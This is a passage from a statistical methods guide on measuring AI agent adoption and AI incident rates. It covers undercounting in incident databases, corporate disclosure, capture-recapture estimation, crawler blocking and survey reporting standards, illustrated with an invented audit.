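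*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, AIAAIC, all of them based on news reports. The paper does not remove duplicates across databases, so the combined total is neither a count of distinct incidents nor an estimate of all incidents.

Developers and deployers rarely add their own accounts of AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that they had responded publicly to 5.8% of new incidents since the AI Incident Database began tracking responses.

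*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and states that none of its counts estimates "incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". The share of events that caused real harm depends on who publishes them. Among 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) caused real harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations of what could go wrong. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none with real harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%.

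#### What companies tell investors

Company filings might help fill the gaps, because US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Risks Count?* with 9,001 incidents from the same three databases. For 1,901 of them, they could compare a company's filings before and after the incident.

In half of these 1,901 incidents (950), the company never disclosed the type of risk, such as privacy violations or false information. The other half is a generous count, because even a vague sentence about flawed AI counted as disclosure. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). All of the incidents had already reached a public database, so companies probably report an even smaller share of those that journalists never hear about.

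Disclosure was especially rare at some of the largest companies. Amazon's filings had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in only 8 of the 150 incidents involving the company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. If so, a heavy AI user could have many incidents and never have a legal reason to report one.

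The study also leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involve no company that files with the US regulator. This requirement excludes private AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high.

UK annual reports contain even less about AI incidents. Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to tag passages in 9,821 reports, and it tagged harm in only seven. When they read those passages, they found that only four of the reports described a real incident. They conclude that the low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen.

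By contrast, companies said they used AI in roughly 2,900 of the reports. An auditor who took both numbers from annual reports would find about one report of an incident for every 700 reports of use. Annual reports are a reasonable source for the number of deployments but a very poor one for incidents, so dividing incidents by deployments would make AI look very safe.

### Dividing one undercount by another

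In the invented audit, the calculated rate is 40 incidents divided by 80 deployments, or 0.50 per deployment. The true rate is 100 divided by 140, or 0.71. The general relationship is:

calculated rate = true rate × (share of incidents counted / share of deployments counted)

Here the shares are 40% and 57%. Their ratio is 0.7, so the calculated rate is 30% too low.

| Incidents counted (of 100) | Deployments counted (of 140) | Calculated rate |
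|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 140 | 0.29 |
| 57 | 80 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

In the second row, a careful auditor uses a random follow-up to recover all 140 deployments, which corrects the denominator, but leaves the incident count uncorrected. The calculated rate then falls from 0.50 to 0.29, further from the true rate. An auditor who can correct only one of the two numbers should publish that number alone, not as part of a rate.

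The errors cancel when the audit counts the same share of incidents as of deployments, as in the third row. This can happen by accident. The audit found organisations that process 198 billion of the list's 470 billion monthly tokens, or 42%, and it counted 40% of incidents. Its rate of 2.0 incidents per 10 billion monthly tokens is therefore close to the true rate of 2.1. But the auditor knows neither percentage and so can't tell which rate to trust.

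An incident report can also add to the count of deployments, because news of a failed agent at an organisation the audit missed shows that the organisation uses agents. Auditors should use that evidence for the adoption rate but be careful about using it for the incident rate. Every organisation counted this way has had at least one incident, so including these organisations makes deployments look more dangerous.

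#### A rising count and a falling rate

Mengesha and colleagues estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought help with them. The estimated failure rate fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, although matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. The researchers used published figures on chatbot use to estimate that failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought this kind of help rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell.

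The same estimates of user numbers appear in the numerator and denominator of this rate, so errors in them mostly cancel out. The fall in the rate depends mainly on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded well, which the researchers applied to every other chatbot. If other companies' models improved more slowly than OpenAI's, the true rate fell by less.

### When openness looks like danger

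The ratio also misleads when an auditor compares organisations. Suppose three banks each run 20 agents and have 10 incidents a year.

| | Open bank | Secretive bank | Bank that publishes only good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents disclosed (of 20) | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents disclosed (of 10) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Calculated rate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The open bank appears four times as dangerous as the secretive one and eight times as dangerous as the one that publishes only good news. Publishing only good news is probably common, since companies gain from announcing AI products and rarely from announcing failures. Kumar and colleagues point out the same effect among vendors, with those that have mature disclosure programmes more visible in the data. They also note that organisations seldom report safeguards that worked.

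Ranking organisations by incident rate would favour those that report fewer of their incidents. An auditor can avoid this by comparing only organisations under the same duty to report, or by publishing each organisation's disclosure practices next to its count.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither, a method called capture–recapture. Biologists count fish in a similar way by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch carries marks.

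Suppose that for a whole industry one database holds 120 incidents, another holds 80, and 24 are in both. The first database contains 24 of the second one's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.30 = 400. In general:

total = incidents on the first list × incidents on the second list / incidents on both

The two databases hold 176 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that 224 are in neither. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 391, with a 95% interval from about 280 to 500.

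That interval accounts only for chance. The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. Incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption, because they are compiled from the same news.

#### Why shared news makes the estimate too low

Suppose that there are really 720 incidents, and that journalists find 120 of them much more interesting than the rest.

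| | All incidents | First list | Second list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 600 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 720 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The formula still gives 400, little more than half the true number. Dramatic incidents tend to reach both lists, and this larger overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. An auditor who could tell the two groups apart would apply the formula to each and get 120 dramatic and 600 ordinary incidents, which add up to the correct total of 720. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups in this way, and estimates how many incidents no reporting system recorded and how many deaths they involved. Estimates for smaller groups are less stable, though. If five ordinary incidents were on both lists instead of four, the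 estimate for that group would fall from 600 to 480.

Grouping doesn't help if one database copies from the other. Suppose the second database copied 12 of the 24 shared incidents from the first. Its own searches would then have found 68 incidents, 12 of which were also on the first list, and the estimate would be 120 × 68 / 12 = 680. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges aviation accident records from many countries, gives no overlap estimate because the compilations that could serve as a second list are already among its sources.

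The estimate of 400 leaves out incidents that could never reach the news, such as a bank's private settlements that have no chance of appearing on either list. An auditor can therefore usually treat it as a rough minimum. However, the estimate is too high if the lists draw on different sources. If one takes English-language reports and the other Chinese ones, for instance, the overlap is small for reasons unrelated to how many incidents are missing.

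#### Matching the records

The estimate also depends on recognising when two records describe the same incident. This is difficult when one database names the software vendor, another names the customer, and the recorded dates are weeks apart.

| Matching error | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 × 80 / 24 | 400 |
| The auditor misses 8 true matches | 120 × 80 / 16 | 600 |
| The auditor matches 8 pairs of different incidents | 120 × 80 / 32 | 300 |
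| The first list contains 20 duplicates | 140 × 80 / 24 | 467 |

Missed matches and duplicates raise a capture–recapture estimate, while lists that draw on the same news lower it, so a plausible total could result from two large errors that offset each other. Allmendinger and colleagues told the language model that grouped their records to keep two records separate when unsure, because a missed match leaves a duplicate but a wrong match erases an incident. This rule is sensible for building a list, but it raises the estimate. An auditor should calculate the total under both a strict and a loose matching rule and publish both results.

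Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture–recapture could count AI agent actions missing from every log, using cases where the true number was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that forwards the logs, then estimated the total from two kinds of log and a record of the system's final state. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

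With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the 277 runs. The logs lost records at the same moments, much as two databases miss the same unreported incidents. The final-state record worked because it didn't pass through the forwarding software. By analogy, an auditor who already has one news-based database would learn more from insurance claims or court filings than from a second one.

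Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one set of simulations, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of intervals that contained the true value from 95% to 40%. In another, the logs lost a fifth more records of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show, and that share dropped to 19%, though the intervals were hardly wider than before.

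### Comparing more and less automated systems

Some questions are about the difference between two rates, such as whether highly automated systems cause more harm than closely supervised ones. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) call this difference an automation gradient and propose using Manski's worst-case bounds and a measure called the E-value to check whether reporting bias could explain it. They haven't yet applied either to real incidents, partly because nobody has the number of deployments at each level of automation.

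To illustrate the bounds, suppose that 100 highly automated deployments have 30 reported incidents and 100 supervised ones have 10, with at most one incident per deployment. If up to half the incidents in each group went unreported, the true counts are 30 to 60 and 10 to 20, so the highly automated group has 10 to 50 more incidents. The supervised group could have as many only if at least two thirds of its incidents went unreported. That is plausible, since 60% of incidents in the invented audit never reached a database.

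The E-value is the smallest strength that an unmeasured factor would need to explain away a ratio between two risks. For a risk ratio *RR* it is:

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

The ratio in the example is 3, so the E-value is about 5.4. To explain the ratio away, a hidden factor such as organisation size would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a risk ratio of at least 5.4. The E-value overstates how robust the ratio is to reporting bias, because the true rates are equal if incidents at highly automated deployments are just three times as likely to become public as incidents elsewhere.

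In the Agent Incident Registry, events in which a generative agent acted were more likely to cause real harm when the system was more autonomous. Real harm occurred in 8% of events involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. The ratio is 6.4 and the E-value is about 12, which seems too large for any hidden factor to explain the difference.

However, harm is linked far more strongly to how an event became public than to autonomy. In the whole registry, 89% of events observed in the field caused real harm, compared with 2% of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Most events involving assistants came from researchers, while most involving autonomous systems came from the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of disclosure types, using the whole registry, the shares of events that caused real harm were 42% for assistants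 and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups used in this adjustment contain only one or two events, but the original gradient is clearly not evidence that autonomy causes harm.

### What insurers' incident index assumes

Insurers want a rate of AI incidents per unit of use, like road deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* approximates this with two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, enforcement and abuse reports from OpenAI, similar reports from Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages, tokens and business spending, and counts business spending twice.

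By 2025 incidents had grown 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. The report, whose authors include insurers and AI researchers, interprets this as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

That reading assumes that the data captured about the same share of incidents in 2025 as in 2023. If the share had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, for example from 50% to 10%, the whole fall would be an artefact. That is a large drop, but the authors suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. Company enforcement figures have the opposite bias, because a firm that spends more on detection finds more abuse. OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold.

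The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two series. A single odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this check can't detect a bias that most of the series share. The index also relies mainly on consumer usage, while insurers are most concerned about businesses. The paper acknowledges that the true number of AI failures in companies is unknown, because companies have reputational reasons to hide them.

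### Mandatory and confidential reporting

Other industries have two ways to learn about failures that news reports miss. A legal duty to report can produce a count if the event that triggers it is clear and hard to hide, such as a fatal air accident. Confidential voluntary reporting encourages people to describe near misses and mistakes, but it doesn't produce a rate. NASA runs such a system for aviation, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports can't show the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

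Voluntary reports rise and fall for reasons unrelated to risk. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that accidents in US commercial aviation help predict later voluntary reports, so a surge in reports may only reflect alarm after an accident. It also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons not to report. News coverage is also a poor guide, because attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer.

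Mandatory reporting covers only those the law names. According to Kumar and colleagues, a public database of security breaches carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents. Reporting rules for AI are still narrow. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which have no duty to publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only the most serious events at a few leading AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026.

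*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents in the United States and an anonymous database, modelled on NASA's, for other incidents. The mandatory reports would also help auditors correct other counts. For example, if organisations under a legal duty reported 50 incidents and a news database held 20 of them, the database would cover 40% of the incidents they reported.

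An auditor can use the confidential approach without waiting for a law by adding a question about incidents to the random follow-up described earlier. Suppose 25 of the 100 missed organisations answer, and the 15 that use agents report 12 incidents between them. A random 20 of the 80 known users report another 13. Multiplying each sample by four gives an estimated 100 incidents (48 + 52) among 140 users (60 + 80), or 0.71 incidents per user. Both totals come from the same interviews, so a secretive organisation is no longer counted in one but missing from the other.

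With only 25 incidents in the two samples, the estimated total could easily be a third too high or too low. People may also admit to using agents but not to the harm those agents caused. The auditor can test this by including a few organisations whose incidents are already public and checking how many of them report those incidents.

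## Comparing audits over time and reporting the result

After one audit of AI agents, a regulator will probably want another a year later to see whether use is growing. The trend between two audits can be right even if both headline rates are wrong, because a constant error cancels:

change in headline rate = change in true rate + change in selection bias

Suppose the headline rate is eight points too low in both years and rises from 20% to 30%. The ten-point rise is correct because the error is the same in both years. But the percentage growth is too high, because the headline rate rose by 50% while the true rate rose from 28% to 38%, or by about 36%.

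The bias usually changes as AI use grows, even if the scanner and the search rules stay the same. The invented audit measured 57% of agent users and 89% of non-users. If those percentages stay the same while the true rate of agent use rises from 28% to 50%, the audit will measure 143 of 250 users and 222 of 250 non-users, and report a headline rate of 39%. The error grows from eight points to eleven, so the audit reports a rise of 19 points instead of 22.

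Odds avoid this problem. The headline odds are always the true odds divided by 1.56, the ratio between the two chances, so the headline and true odds both grow 2.6-fold. An auditor with good reason to think detection hasn't changed should compare odds as well as rates.

### A fall that didn't happen

Suppose the auditor repeats the audit on 30 June 2027, and the same 140 of the 500 organisations use agents. But 50 more organisations now block the scanner, including 20 that use agents.

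| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed organisations | 100 | 150 |
| Agent users among them | 60 | 80 |
| Measured organisations | 400 | 350 |
| Agent users among them | 80 | 60 |
| Headline rate | 20% | 17.1% |
| True rate | 28% | 28% |
| Worst-case bounds | 16% to 36% | 12% to 42% |

The headline rate falls by almost three points although no organisation has stopped using agents. The auditor can find out why by checking the 2026 data for the 50 newly missed organisations. Of these, 40% used agents, compared with 17% of the 350 that the audit can still measure. This is direct evidence that agent users are becoming unmeasurable faster than other organisations.

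The simplest remedy is a fixed panel, which compares only the organisations that the audit measured in both years. Sixty of the 350 used agents in 2026 and the same 60 did in 2027, so the panel correctly shows no change, but its rate of 17.1% is still far too low. It also misses changes among organisations that dropped out of view. If ten of the newly blocked organisations had started using agents during the year, the true rate would have risen to 30% and the panel would still show no change. A fixed panel also becomes outdated because it excludes organisations founded after the first audit. To address this, the auditor can add new ones each year and compare each pair of consecutive years separately.

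Publishing bounds for each year shows that the two headline rates alone establish little about how adoption changed. The true rate could have fallen by as much as 24 points (from 36% to 12%) or risen by as much as 26 (from 16% to 42%). If the auditor assumes that no organisation gave up agents during the year, the range narrows to a rise of 0 to 26 points. That assumption is reasonable for agents in regular use but not for pilots, which companies often abandon.

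When the method changes, the auditor should run the old and new methods together at least once. Suppose that in 2027 the auditor also opens the blocked websites by hand, which raises the number of measured organisations to 430 and the number of users found to 105. The headline rate is then 24.4%, up 4.4 points since 2026. The old method gives 17.1% on the same date, so the new method added 7.3 points, more than the whole increase. An overlap like this would have shown how much of the Census Bureau's seven-point jump in late 2025 came from its new question.

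A method can also change without the auditor noticing. Gundelach and colleagues found that Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, identified itself as "HeadlessChrome" when it ran without a visible window. When they revisited the sites that had refused only this configuration, using the label of an ordinary Chrome browser, 590 of the 784 that responded gave them access. A software update that changed the label could therefore change an audit's coverage.

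### Is crawler blocking growing?

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that the share of pages excluding AI crawlers had grown since 2023, while the share excluding Google's search crawler had stayed stable. By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully excluded GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in their robots.txt files.

Network providers have also started refusing these crawlers. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would also block both training crawlers and AI agents by default on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. Cloudflare has since softened part of that plan. According to Rijo (2026), in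 *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, site owners can now refuse training while staying in search results. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training.

How these rules affect an audit depends on how the auditor collects evidence. An ordinary browser isn't an AI crawler, although Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare also blocks unverified bots by default. The new default affects audits that send AI agents to read pages. It also affects audits that rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because many sites treat the archive's crawler as a training crawler. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that anyone who builds a time series from this archive must address whether successive crawls are comparable.

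The growth is uneven. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, checked the robots.txt files of 600 randomly sampled start-up websites in October 2026. Only 18 of the 569 sites with a usable result (3.2%) excluded any training crawler, and 82% didn't mention AI crawlers at all. Start-ups want people to find them, and their sites are mostly marketing and documentation. But a robots.txt file is only a request, so the study can't show how many of these sites block crawlers at the network level.

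Weiss and colleagues give some reason to expect that tighter blocking would hide heavy AI users. Cloudflare's customers include more than 40% of the Fortune 500 and nearly 80% of leading AI companies, while its network serves a little over 20% of the web. But a company may buy other Cloudflare services without putting its main website behind the network, so these figures don't establish that heavy AI users' websites are more likely to be on it. The auditor can check by comparing trends for organisations with different providers.

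| Change between audits | Effect on the records | Push on the headline trend |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms and AI companies block more scanners | The audit misses more heavy users | Down |
| Small businesses on free plans block more scanners | The audit misses more light users | Up |
| A new law makes companies disclose their AI use | Silent companies become recorded users | Up |
| Companies start to write about AI they already had | Silent companies become recorded users | Up |
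| Agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" | A search for the old term produces false zeros | Down |

Disclosure can change a lot over time. The share of S&P 500 firms that reported no AI activity of their own fell by 50 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, but Yu and colleagues' data can't show how much of that drop came from new AI activity and how much from new disclosure.

An auditor can reconstruct part of this history for any target list. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) did so for news sites, using the Internet Archive's most recent copy of each site's robots.txt file before each date. If the same search showed that 20 of the organisations in the invented audit had added exclusions since 2026, the auditor would know to examine those first.

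### Standards an auditor can borrow

Survey researchers faced a similar problem with falling response rates. When US agencies first compared their household surveys using common definitions, they confirmed that nonresponse was rising, but suspected that changes in their own procedures might explain the rise. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) recounts this history in *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), which also sets out codes for surveys of organisations. Most of the audit's codes closely match codes in that document.

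| Audit code | Nearest AAPOR code |
|---|---|
| Valid reading | Complete |
| Blocked | Eligible, no contact because of a technological barrier |
| Unreachable | Eligible, no contact, or unknown eligibility if the organisation may have closed |
| Excluded | Eligible, not attempted |
| Silent, or not visible from outside | None |

AAPOR classifies call-blocking technology as a failure to make contact, not a refusal. The same classification suits a firewall that blocks every scanner, whatever the organisation thinks of the audit. The last row has no survey equivalent because survey researchers ask a direct question, while outside-in auditors have to interpret what organisations choose to publish.

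Three of AAPOR's rules apply directly to these audits. Researchers should say which response rate they are reporting, since several formulas exist. The minimum rate divides complete interviews by all cases that are eligible or might be. They should keep the result of every attempt instead of overwriting it, because an auditor needs that history to base a correction on the number of attempts. They should not count data from other sources as responses.

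Under that last rule, the 400 readings in the invented audit aren't responses. AAPOR describes a separate "extraction rate", developed at Statistics Canada, for data taken from administrative records. The audit's extraction rate is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The 25 follow-up interviews bring the share of organisations with usable data to 85%, but the auditor shouldn't call that a response rate.

Some of the unreachable organisations may no longer exist. Amaya, Marlar and English (2025), in *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility*, explain that researchers can assume all, some or none of the doubtful cases belong in the survey. If all ten unreachable organisations have closed, the invented audit's coverage is 400 out of 490, or 82%, and its bounds are 16.3% to 34.7%. Amaya and colleagues require researchers to justify their assumption and never to choose it to raise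 the response rate.

For web scans, Gundelach and colleagues recommend four things that every study should report:

1. the browser engine, its version and whether it ran with a visible window
2. the share of visits that failed or met a block
3. the companies that deliver the sampled websites
4. any measures the researchers took, or deliberately didn't take, to disguise the scanner

Few studies meet even the simpler reporting requirements. In a review of 81 papers, 46% gave the browser's version and 20% said how the browser identified itself to websites. Gundelach and colleagues expect blocking to increase, partly because 46% of the sites they successfully scanned already checked for signs of an automated browser, a far larger share than blocked one. They recommend repeating such measurements over time.

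Mehri and colleagues also fixed their classification rules before collecting the data and recorded a digital fingerprint of the document containing them. They kept the document in their own repository and admit that outsiders can't verify the first fingerprint. An auditor could avoid this weakness by filing the rules with a public registry.

### A completed report

The table combines these standards with the corrections from earlier sections. The auditor could publish it on one page.

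| Item | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of organisations with at least one AI agent in regular use on 30 June 2026, each parent organisation counted once |
| Target list | 500 named organisations, 100 in technology and finance and 400 in other sectors |
| Scan conditions | Firefox 151 with a visible window, one data centre, no disguise; 25% of the list uses providers that block many scanners |
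| Valid readings | 400 (80 users, 320 non-users) |
| Blocked | 30 |
| Unreachable | 10 |
| Not visible from outside | 25 |
| Silent | 30 |
| Excluded | 5 |
| Raw rate | 20% (80 of 400) |
| Reweighted rate | 23.4% by sector; 25% by sector and job adverts |
| Worst-case bounds | 16% to 36% |
| Sensitivity, by odds ratio within each sector group | 1: 23.4%; 2: 26%; 4: 28.6%; 6: 30% |
| Tipping point for "no more than a quarter use agents" | Odds ratio of 1.5 within each sector group, or 3.3 overall |
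| Follow-up | 25 of the 100 missed organisations, drawn at random; all answered and 15 use agents |
| Rate after follow-up | 28%, margin of error 3.4 points |

An auditor who hasn't done a follow-up should leave those rows in and write "none". A repeated audit needs a column for each year and an extra row for the panel. If the audit reports a share of workers instead of organisations, coverage must also be a share of workers.

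### Three ways to word the finding

| Wording | How a reader will probably take it |
|---|---|
| "Only 20% of companies use AI agents." | As a fact about all companies. It is wrong even for the 500 on the list. |
| "Of the 400 companies we could measure, 20% use AI agents." | As a fair estimate for the other 100 too. The sentence is true, but it doesn't warn readers that the missing companies may differ. |
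| "We estimate that 28% of the 500 listed companies had an AI agent in regular use on 30 June 2026, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Public sources gave no reading for 100 companies, so we interviewed 25 of those, chosen at random." | As an estimate for a named list on a given date, with a stated way of dealing with the missing companies. |

Without a follow-up, the auditor could write: "At least 16% and at most 36% of the 500 listed companies use AI agents. Adjusting for sector gives 23%, which is probably too low because companies that run agents internally are harder to measure."

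### When an audit publishes only two numbers

Many audits publish much less than this. A reader who knows the headline rate, the size of the list and the number of organisations the audit failed to measure can calculate how many users it found, the worst-case bounds, and the overall tipping point for any claim in the report. But the reader can't reweight the rate without knowing which kinds of organisations were missing, and can't correct for false zeros if the auditor counted failed measurements as non-use.

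Mehri and colleagues publish a count for every outcome, including the 31 of 600 sites for which they couldn't determine a result. Readers can therefore calculate that the share of sites excluding a training crawler is between 18 out of 600 (3.0%) and 49 out of 600 (8.2%). The published interval of 2.0% to 4.9% covers only sampling error.

Following the robots.txt standard, they also counted seven sites as having no restrictions even though these sites returned codes often used for refusals, but they warn that a firewall may have refused the scanner. Treating those seven as missing too gives an upper bound of 56 out of 600, or 9.3%. The true share is probably much closer to 3%, since 19 of the 31 undetermined sites had redirect problems, which were mostly or entirely unrelated to crawlers.
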